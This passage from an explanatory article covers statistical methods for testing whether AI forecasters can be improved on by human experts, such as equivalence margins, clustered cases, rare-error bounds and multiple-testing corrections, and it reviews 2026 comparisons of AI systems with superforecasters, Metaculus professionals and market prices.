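In the top two rows, which cover 100 and 1,600 claims, the handlers' average is the same and doesn't differ significantly from zero, but the insurer can rule out a worthwhile gain only with the larger sample. With 10,000 claims, the handlers clearly have some skill, so the AI isn't strictly efficient relative to them, but the gain from their corrections would be too small to matter to the insurer.

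If the handlers know nothing about the AI's errors, the insurer needs about 550 claims for an 80% chance of a pass. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) provides a spreadsheet and software for planning sample sizes in this way.

The margin should depend on what people will do with the result. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of patients with back pain, who rate their pain on a 100-millimetre line. Researchers may ignore differences below 9 millimetres, because patients say they feel slightly better once the difference reaches that size. The insurer could instead compare the cost of disputes that better estimates would prevent with the cost of the handlers' time.

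A margin for the Brier score can look stricter than it is. The insurer's margin of 0.0025 allows a predictable error of 5 percentage points on every claim, and a margin of 0.01 would allow 10 points. To rule out errors of 2 points, the insurer would need a margin of 0.0004 and about 3,400 claims.

### Why 500 questions can be worth five

The calculations so far assume that the cases are independent. Suppose an AI forecasts 500 contests in one national election from polls that overstate one party's support everywhere. Anyone who says the AI's forecasts for that party are too high will be right in hundreds of contests, perhaps because of a single lucky guess about the polls.

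If n cases come in groups of m, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Here ρ is the correlation between two cases from the same group in whatever the testers are averaging, such as s·(Y − p).

| 500 questions about | Independent cases if ρ = 0.05 | Independent cases if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 events | 500 | 500 |
| 250 events, two questions each | 476 | 417 |
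| 50 events, ten questions each | 345 | 179 |
| 5 events, 100 questions each | 84 | 24 |
| 1 event | 19 | 5 |

More questions about the same event soon stop helping. With ρ = 0.2, a million questions about one election provide only about as much information as five independent cases. Testers also need more than one election to estimate ρ, because they can't tell from a single election how different the errors would have been in another.

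Repeating the same task has the same problem. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes an experiment with 36 coding tasks and 13 repeats of each. The denominator in the formula above ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome measured, so the 468 comparisons for a model were worth about 38 to 195 independent ones.

When test cases come in groups, testers can compute *clustered standard errors*, which treat each group as the unit of evidence. Miller did this for a reading test with several questions about each passage, and the standard error was three times as large as the usual formula gave. Reducing it to the usual formula's figure would have taken about nine times as many passages.

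Shared events can also make a reckless forecaster look skilled. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine an AI that forecasts American politics in 2025 from the viewpoint of September 2024. If it assumes one candidate will win the presidential election and guesses right, it may do very well on dozens of questions. The paper recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods and changing the date of the forecasts as well as the date of the outcomes. If only the outcome dates changed, the same election would still be the main unknown in every period.

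Judgements are also grouped by expert, so a thousand judgements by four claims handlers may be good evidence about those four but little evidence about claims handlers in general.

### Rare, large errors

Suppose the insurer's handlers look through 300 claims and find no gross error in the AI's estimates. If such errors occur at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is 5% when r is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 300 claims, the true rate could still be 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the insurer would need 3,000 claims without a gross error.

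The rule also applies to each kind of case separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for side effects in subgroups of patients. If only 30 of the 300 claims involved floods, the AI could be making gross errors on up to about 10% of flood claims.

It also assumes that the handlers would notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask, when a drug is reported to have had no serious side effects, how carefully the researchers looked for them. If the handlers would catch only half of the gross errors, the true rate could still be 2% even if they found none in 300 claims.

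The equivalence test can't replace this check. If the AI is 90 percentage points too low on one claim in 1,000, correcting those errors would lower the Brier score by only about 0.0008. That is well below the insurer's margin, even if each of those claims leads to a ruinous lawsuit. The insurer could weight errors by their cost, but a few expensive claims would then dominate the average, so the insurer would need many more claims to get a precise result.

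Testers can also search deliberately for rare errors, as researchers did when they trained an adversary against KataGo. This is a much better way to find weaknesses than random sampling, but it doesn't show how often those weaknesses matter in ordinary use. Testers should therefore keep the cases they searched for separate from the random sample.

### Searching for weaknesses without fooling yourself

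An expert who studies an AI's past errors will come up with many possible rules, such as "it underrates disputes over roofs". If testers check 20 worthless rules, each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look real. The chance is the same if they test 20 experts who know nothing.

The best protection is to search for rules in one set of cases and confirm them in another. Suppose the handlers propose 100 rules, of which five are real, and each test has 80% power.

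| | Real rules | Worthless rules |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 5 | 95 |
| Significant in the first set of claims | 4 | about 5 |
| Significant again in fresh claims | about 3 | about 0.2 |

More than half of the apparent discoveries from the search are false, but nearly all of those that survive confirmation are real. The fresh claims also give a fairer estimate of how much each rule helps, just as they give a fairer estimate of an expert's skill when she was picked for her past results. If the handlers revise a rule after seeing the fresh claims, they need another fresh set to test it.

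When testers can't get a second set, they can require stronger evidence for each result. Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either method to every comparison the researchers ran, including those they might have preferred not to report.

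A hypothesis named before the analysis needs less correction for multiple testing than one found by searching the data. Dominus (2026) tested 527 forecasters in *The Copier Line* and interpreted two of the results without correction because other people had already singled out those forecasters.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) is a good example of careful practice. It compares different prompts on the same 100 forecasting questions. The researchers registered their main analysis in advance, allowed for some questions being harder than others, and used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to correct for the number of prompts tested.

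### Choosing the cases

The safest cases are those whose outcomes nobody knows yet because, as the research organization Epoch AI notes, an AI can't have learned the answers in training. But testers may have to wait months or years for the results, so many use past events and try to hide the outcomes from the AI.

Hiding the answers to past questions from an AI is hard because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, a question can reveal its own answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and testers put the question to an AI in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have a known answer in 2025 only if she had died. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had this kind of flaw. Testers should use a past question only if they could have checked every possible answer by the date of the test.

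A model's stated training cutoff is also unreliable. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o that its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the official date. The model then gave the correct day of a meeting that month between Presidents Biden and Xi, though it had previously answered that it had no information about the meeting. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the meeting in October. The release date is a safer limit if the model can't search the web.

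Testers also need to define the population that the cases represent, such as every household claim that an insurer's northern offices receive between March and June. They can then take a random sample from it. If they pick interesting claims by hand, nobody can tell which population the result applies to.

Even a large question set can cover a narrow range of topics. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions from 2024, which shows that about half came from a single database of armed conflicts. An AI with predictable errors about elections could easily have passed a test based on its average performance across that set.

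Routine and unusual cases need separate results. If 5% of claims are unusual, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about 50 of them, too few to detect anything but a very large error. The insurer could test 500 routine and 500 unusual claims instead. To get an overall figure, it would weight the routine result at 95% and the unusual result at 5%. It has to define "unusual" using only facts that are in the file when the AI makes its estimate, because a definition that uses the outcome would create errors that nobody could have predicted.

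A test also needs separate results for events with very different probabilities. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions concern events with a 50% chance and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others gets an overall Brier score of about 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the rest gets a better score, about 0.1. An expert could therefore be extremely good at correcting an AI's estimates of rare events but barely change its average score.

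Test results support conclusions only about the population from which the cases were sampled. If a system passes a test on household insurance claims from March to June, that is not evidence about how it would do on commercial claims or on claims after winter storms.

### When a result goes out of date

A result applies to the version of the AI that the testers froze, including its instructions and search tools. An update can remove a predictable error or introduce a new one. For example, the correction that improved the AIA Forecaster's probabilities in 2025 made GPT-5.1's worse. Developers sometimes change a hosted system without telling its users, so testers can periodically rerun a few old cases and compare the new estimates with the old ones, which requires no new outcomes. If the estimates differ by more than they usually do between runs, the original result may no longer apply.

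The human data in a comparison also goes out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for ForecastBench in 2024. Its comparison with AI systems from 2026 therefore relies on statistical extrapolation, which the institute says becomes less reliable over time. The institute plans to collect a new round of predictions in autumn 2026.

An AI that passed a test could later fail it, without having changed, if someone publishes a weakness. This could have happened to KataGo when news of the ring trap came out. A failing result can also go out of date if the developer fixes the weakness. So a report should give the date of the test, the exact version of the AI, and any published weaknesses the experts knew about.

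### A specimen protocol

Before collecting any answers from its handlers, the insurer could write down the following.

| What to fix | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| The AI | Version 3.2, with its current instructions and no web search; one estimate per claim, saved on arrival |
| The outcome | Y = 1 if the claimant files a formal dispute within 12 months, according to the court register |
| The population | Household claims that the northern offices receive between March and June |
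| The sample | 1,540 claims at random for the main test, plus every other unusual claim in the period; separate results for routine and unusual claims |
| The experts | Twelve handlers with at least five years' experience, one per claim, assigned at random |
| Their information | The same file that the AI reads; in a separate arm, handlers may also phone the claimant |
| Their conditions | 15 minutes per claim, the usual office software but no other AI, and pay that depends on the score |
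| Practice | 50 old estimates from the same version, with outcomes |
| Their answers | "Too low", "too high" or "no view", and a size in percentage points |
| The main measure | The average of s·(Y − p) over claims on which the handler has a view |
| The margin | A best gain of 0.0025 on those claims |
| The number of claims | 550 independent answers are needed. Handlers should have a view on half the claims, or about five per street or storm. With ρ = 0.1, that means 550 × 1.4 = 770 answers, from 1,540 claims |
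| Groups | Claims from the same street or storm count as one group in the standard errors |
| Gross errors | Any dispute to which the AI gave less than 5% and the handler more than 60%; the report gives the number found and the highest rate consistent with it |
| Other hypotheses | Up to ten rules, which the handlers find in last year's claims and write down before the test, with Holm's correction |
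| Missing data | Claims that the claimant withdraws are left out; the report gives their number |
| Stopping | No analysis until every outcome is known |
| The verdict | Pass if the whole 90% interval for the best gain is below the margin, fail if it is all above, otherwise inconclusive |
| Expiry | A new test after any update to the AI, any newly published weakness, or two years |

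## AI forecasters against superforecasters and markets

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human forecasters in two well-known comparisons. But equal accuracy doesn't make an AI epistemically efficient if its forecasts still differ from those of the human forecasters.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus has been comparing teams of people with teams of bots since 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the newest result, from December. Ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935).

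The points are *head-to-head scores*. If an event happens, the bot team scores

100 × ln(p/h),

where p is the bots' probability for the event and h is the Pros'. If it doesn't happen, 1 − p and 1 − h take their place. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, such as 49% instead of 60%. An average of −0.26 means a difference of about a quarter of 1%.

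| Period | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

(The last interval is an estimate from the p-value.)

The Pros were clearly ahead in three of the first four quarters, and the gap had nearly closed by spring 2026. The summer p-value of 0.935 is not strong evidence of a tie, because the summer interval is wider than the spring one. The Pros' true lead in the summer could have been 6 points, more than their 4.5-point lead over the top bot alone in the spring.

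Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares a team of bots with the Pros on 99 questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, so they had the latest news, but they couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the bot team by its results on other questions, to avoid rewarding bots that were just lucky on these 99.

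In the spring, the Pro and bot teams finished nearly level. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. In the individual ranking, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. The bots may have gained more from pooling their forecasts because the Pros had already seen one another's. By the summer, only four Pros finished above every bot.

### How ForecastBench works

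The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench covers many more AI systems than Metaculus's comparison. Each round has 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet, half of each kind:

- *Dataset questions* come from templates that a program fills in with data such as share prices, economic statistics or counts of armed conflicts. One might ask whether a share will cost more next month than it does today.
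- *Market questions* come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and many concern one-off events.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, models on the main leaderboard receive the market's forecast with each market question. That forecast is ten days old by the time entrants must submit their own. Entrants can also use tools such as web search, so some may find a newer market forecast.

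The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and the AI systems of 2026 have answered different ones. To compare them, the institute adjusts every Brier score for the difficulty of the question. On a market question, difficulty is the squared error of the market price, m, on the day forecasts were due. The adjusted score is therefore

(Y − p)² − (Y − m)²,

and a negative score means that the forecaster beat the market.

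Suppose the price is 80% and a forecaster says 70%. Her adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.04 = +0.05 if the event happens, and 0.49 − 0.64 = −0.15 if it doesn't. If 80% is the true chance, she averages +0.01, which is worse than the 0 she would get by repeating the price. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well other forecasters did on them.

The institute then converts the average adjusted score into a *Brier Index*:

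(1 − √(C + average adjusted score)) × 100.

Here C is the average difficulty of all market questions. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores about 50. The overall result is the unweighted average of the market index and the dataset index.

### The parity claim

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and gives the final probability.

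The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but the institute would have needed an equivalence test to establish parity. It acknowledged that the intervals overlap substantially and that the scores may shift as more questions resolve.

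Cassi was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that counts only dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

Parity came sooner than most people had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* had projected parity in May 2027 by extrapolating past progress, with an interval from April 2026 to May 2028. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028.

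Alur and colleagues had already claimed in 2025 that the AIA Forecaster was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Their system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. They compared the two on the same questions, an advantage over the 2026 comparison. But the outcomes were already known, so leaked answers could have helped the AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* does not accept such backtests as conclusive evidence of parity, though it considers this one the best of them.

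The superforecaster round planned for autumn 2026 would allow a live comparison on shared questions, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticized the parity claim later in July. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, but several of its objections are reasonable.

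Its main objection is that the institute compared human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024 with AI systems that keep improving. This doesn't invalidate a claim about the superforecasters of 2024. But superforecasters may have become more accurate since then, partly by using AI themselves, and nobody can tell from the old forecasts whether they have.

The company also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. It cites randomized research in which teams beat individuals. However, the benchmark uses the median of about 40 superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than one person's forecast. A reader's comment under *How well can large language models predict the future* calls it unfair to compare a single language model with a crowd, though this doesn't apply to Cassi,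 which combines several models. The median was a strong comparator, but a team that discussed questions and updated its forecasts would probably have been stronger.

Good Judgment then criticizes the questions. Two of the institute's examples of market questions were whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. An AI can quickly look up sports and climate records, but the company's clients tend to ask about new geopolitical risks, for which there is little data. If the clients' questions are harder for AI, the benchmark will overstate how well AI would do on them.

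Some superforecasters had raised similar doubts in the institute's own survey, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. One pointed out that developers can enter many systems, so one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

The last objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. The institute had earlier reported a correlation of 0.994 between the forecasts of GPT-4.5, a 2025 model, and the prices in its prompts. Such a high correlation is suspicious but hard to interpret. About half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so any sensible forecaster will mostly agree with the market.

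Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. The company says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. For example, they gave the September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s. But a trader who paid 92 cents for a contract worth $1 if the cut happened would have made only 8 cents. The Federal Reserve normally makes eight such decisions a year, so it would take a long time to show that an advantage this small was real.

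### Does anyone beat the market price?

In August 2026, Dominus, a pseudonymous forum writer, tested 527 ForecastBench forecasters against the market price. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price and none was significantly more accurate.

Dominus also calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the price in the prompt, and proposed it as the zero point for judging whether a forecaster had added anything.

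| Forecast | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| A copy of the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| The market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Seeing the market price made the institute's own models much more accurate, but they would have done even better by repeating the price unchanged. This is strong evidence that the models were not efficient relative to the traders. The superforecasters, who had also seen the price, improved on it.

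In the published figures, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 on questions where the market's was 0.1003, so their average adjusted score was −0.0173. With C at 0.0769, the formula gives an index of 75.6, which matches the leaderboard.

However, Dominus's summary that 442 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown is too strong. The test compared them with the price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the one in the prompt. A forecaster who copied the older price on enough questions would count as significantly worse than the market. On the public leaderboard, 88% of entries scored no better than the newer price, but only 75% scored no better than the older one.

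There is some evidence that Cassi and the superforecasters both beat the market, but it isn't conclusive. No forecaster significantly beat the market price after correction for 527 tests, which meant a single winner would need a p-value of about 0.0001. Cassi's was 0.004, and it would probably pass if it kept the same average lead over about twice as many questions. Without the correction, which Dominus considers unnecessary for these two, both did significantly better than the market.

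The evidence on human forecasters is particularly thin. The superforecasters answered 90 market questions, of which only 57 had resolved two years later. Because the market and dataset halves count equally, each of these 57 questions carries about nine times as much weight as each of the 521 resolved dataset questions. If the superforecasters' median for one event that happened had been 45% instead of 80%, their average adjusted score would have been worse by 0.0046, almost exactly Cassi's lead over them.

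That lead is 0.0047, and Dominus's intervals imply a margin of error of about 0.024. The true difference could therefore be larger than the superforecasters' lead over the market. Showing that the two sides are equivalent to within 0.01 would take about 13 times as many questions on each side, or roughly 750 for the superforecasters. Fewer would probably be enough if both sides answered the same questions.

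### Did the AI improve, or did the scale change?

In April 2026, the superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By August, the superforecasters' score had fallen 4.7 points to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed, and the AI system Cassi led with 76.6.

Dominus traced the fall to C, which rose by about 37% as harder questions entered the pool. A higher C lowers everyone's index. If C had stayed at its April value, the superforecasters would still have scored 80.3 and Cassi about 81.5, so Cassi's lead wasn't an artefact of the scale.

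In April, the leading AI's index score was about half a point below what a forecaster would get by copying the market price on the due date. In August, Cassi's score was more than four points above that benchmark. Index values from different months aren't comparable, so the adjusted scores or the distance from the market are better measures of progress on ForecastBench.

### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants had forecast events that would resolve by September.

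Leaked answers can't explain the result, because the AI systems made their forecasts before the events happened. AI systems also took three of the top five places, so the result didn't depend on one lucky entry. But all three may have been lucky in the same way, because many forecasting bots use the same few language models and read the same news.

A rank doesn't show how much better the winner was. In Metaculus's spring comparison, the top Pro averaged 25.3 points against the other entrants (95% interval 18.9 to 31.7), and the Pro in twelfth place averaged 18.6 (10.5 to 26.6). These intervals overlap, so luck could have changed much of the order from first to twelfth place, even after about 99 questions each.

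The number of entrants can also be misleading, because bots can easily answer every question and most people don't. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup, which puts it in the top 3%. But it was also 33rd among the 54 people who answered more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it was in that group.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". But the author thinks AI forecasters are now close to human performance, after believing the opposite a year earlier.

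### Which tests of efficiency have been run?

Most of this evidence ranks AI systems against people. A ranking based on a proper scoring rule can show that an AI is inefficient. The head-to-head score is such a rule, so the bot teams were clearly not efficient relative to the Pros in three of the four quarters of 2024–25. The 2026 scores are inconclusive.

Metaculus's scores also amount to a betting test, because they measure how fast the Pros' money would have grown if they had bet against the bots with Kelly's stakes. Over the 93 questions from April to June 2025, the Pros would have multiplied their money by about 120 million. Over the 99 questions in spring 2026, they would have multiplied it by only 3.4, well short of the 20 needed to reject efficiency. (Many of the questions were open at the same time, so these figures are not strict tests.)

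If the two teams were equally accurate in 2026, the bots would still have been inefficient, because the teams often disagreed. The spring interval implies that the head-to-head score on a single question was typically about 18 points in either direction. With that much disagreement, averaging the two teams' forecasts would have raised the bots' score by about 1 point per question, give or take 1.8. Metaculus could calculate the exact gain from its own data, but testing the average on several seasons would be better.

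Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) is the closest thing to an encompassing test on ForecastBench data. It measures how much a forecast improves a prediction that already uses the market price, scored by the average log of the probability given to the actual outcome.

| Forecasters | Gain beyond the market price | Bets needed to multiply a stake by 20 |
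|---|---|---|
| Language models, 25 rounds from 2024 to 2026 | about 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| Superforecasters, one round in 2024 | about 0.09 | about 33 |

The last column assumes a bettor could keep exploiting the gain against the market with optimal stakes. The models' gain did not rise over the two years, even though later rounds included much newer models.

If the 2024 models' forecasts contained almost no information beyond the market price and the superforecasters' forecasts did, the superforecasters could probably have improved the models' forecasts. But the superforecasters' result comes from only 56 questions, and the models were ones the institute runs with standard prompts rather than specialized systems like Cassi's. Outside entries that did their own research seemed to add slightly more information, though Vaticinus Research considers that result fragile. The paper is a preprint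 from a group that builds forecasting systems.

Neither Metaculus nor the Forecasting Research Institute let the human forecasters in these comparisons correct the leading AI's forecasts. Good Judgment argues that superforecasters and AI should work together, which suggests it expects people to improve on the AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions a study of 991 people whose accuracy improved by 24–28% with help from GPT-4 Turbo, but this result shows how much the AI helped people, not whether people could improve the AI's own forecasts.

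People could look for some plausible errors in AI forecasts. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says that AI forecasters can't read some web pages that people can, and sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts at the institute think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. It also says that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A person could therefore call an AI's forecasts of AI progress too low, although a single shared surprise might explain several years of such errors.

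The institute could test this in its next superforecaster round by saving a leading AI's forecasts, showing them to the superforecasters along with the AI's reasoning, and asking for corrections. It should also record the superforecasters' unaided probabilities and have a second AI try to correct the same forecasts. Each round has 250 market questions, but only about 125 have prices that aren't close to 0% or 100%. That would be just about enough to detect an average error of 10 percentage points. Detecting an average error of 5 points could take five rounds.
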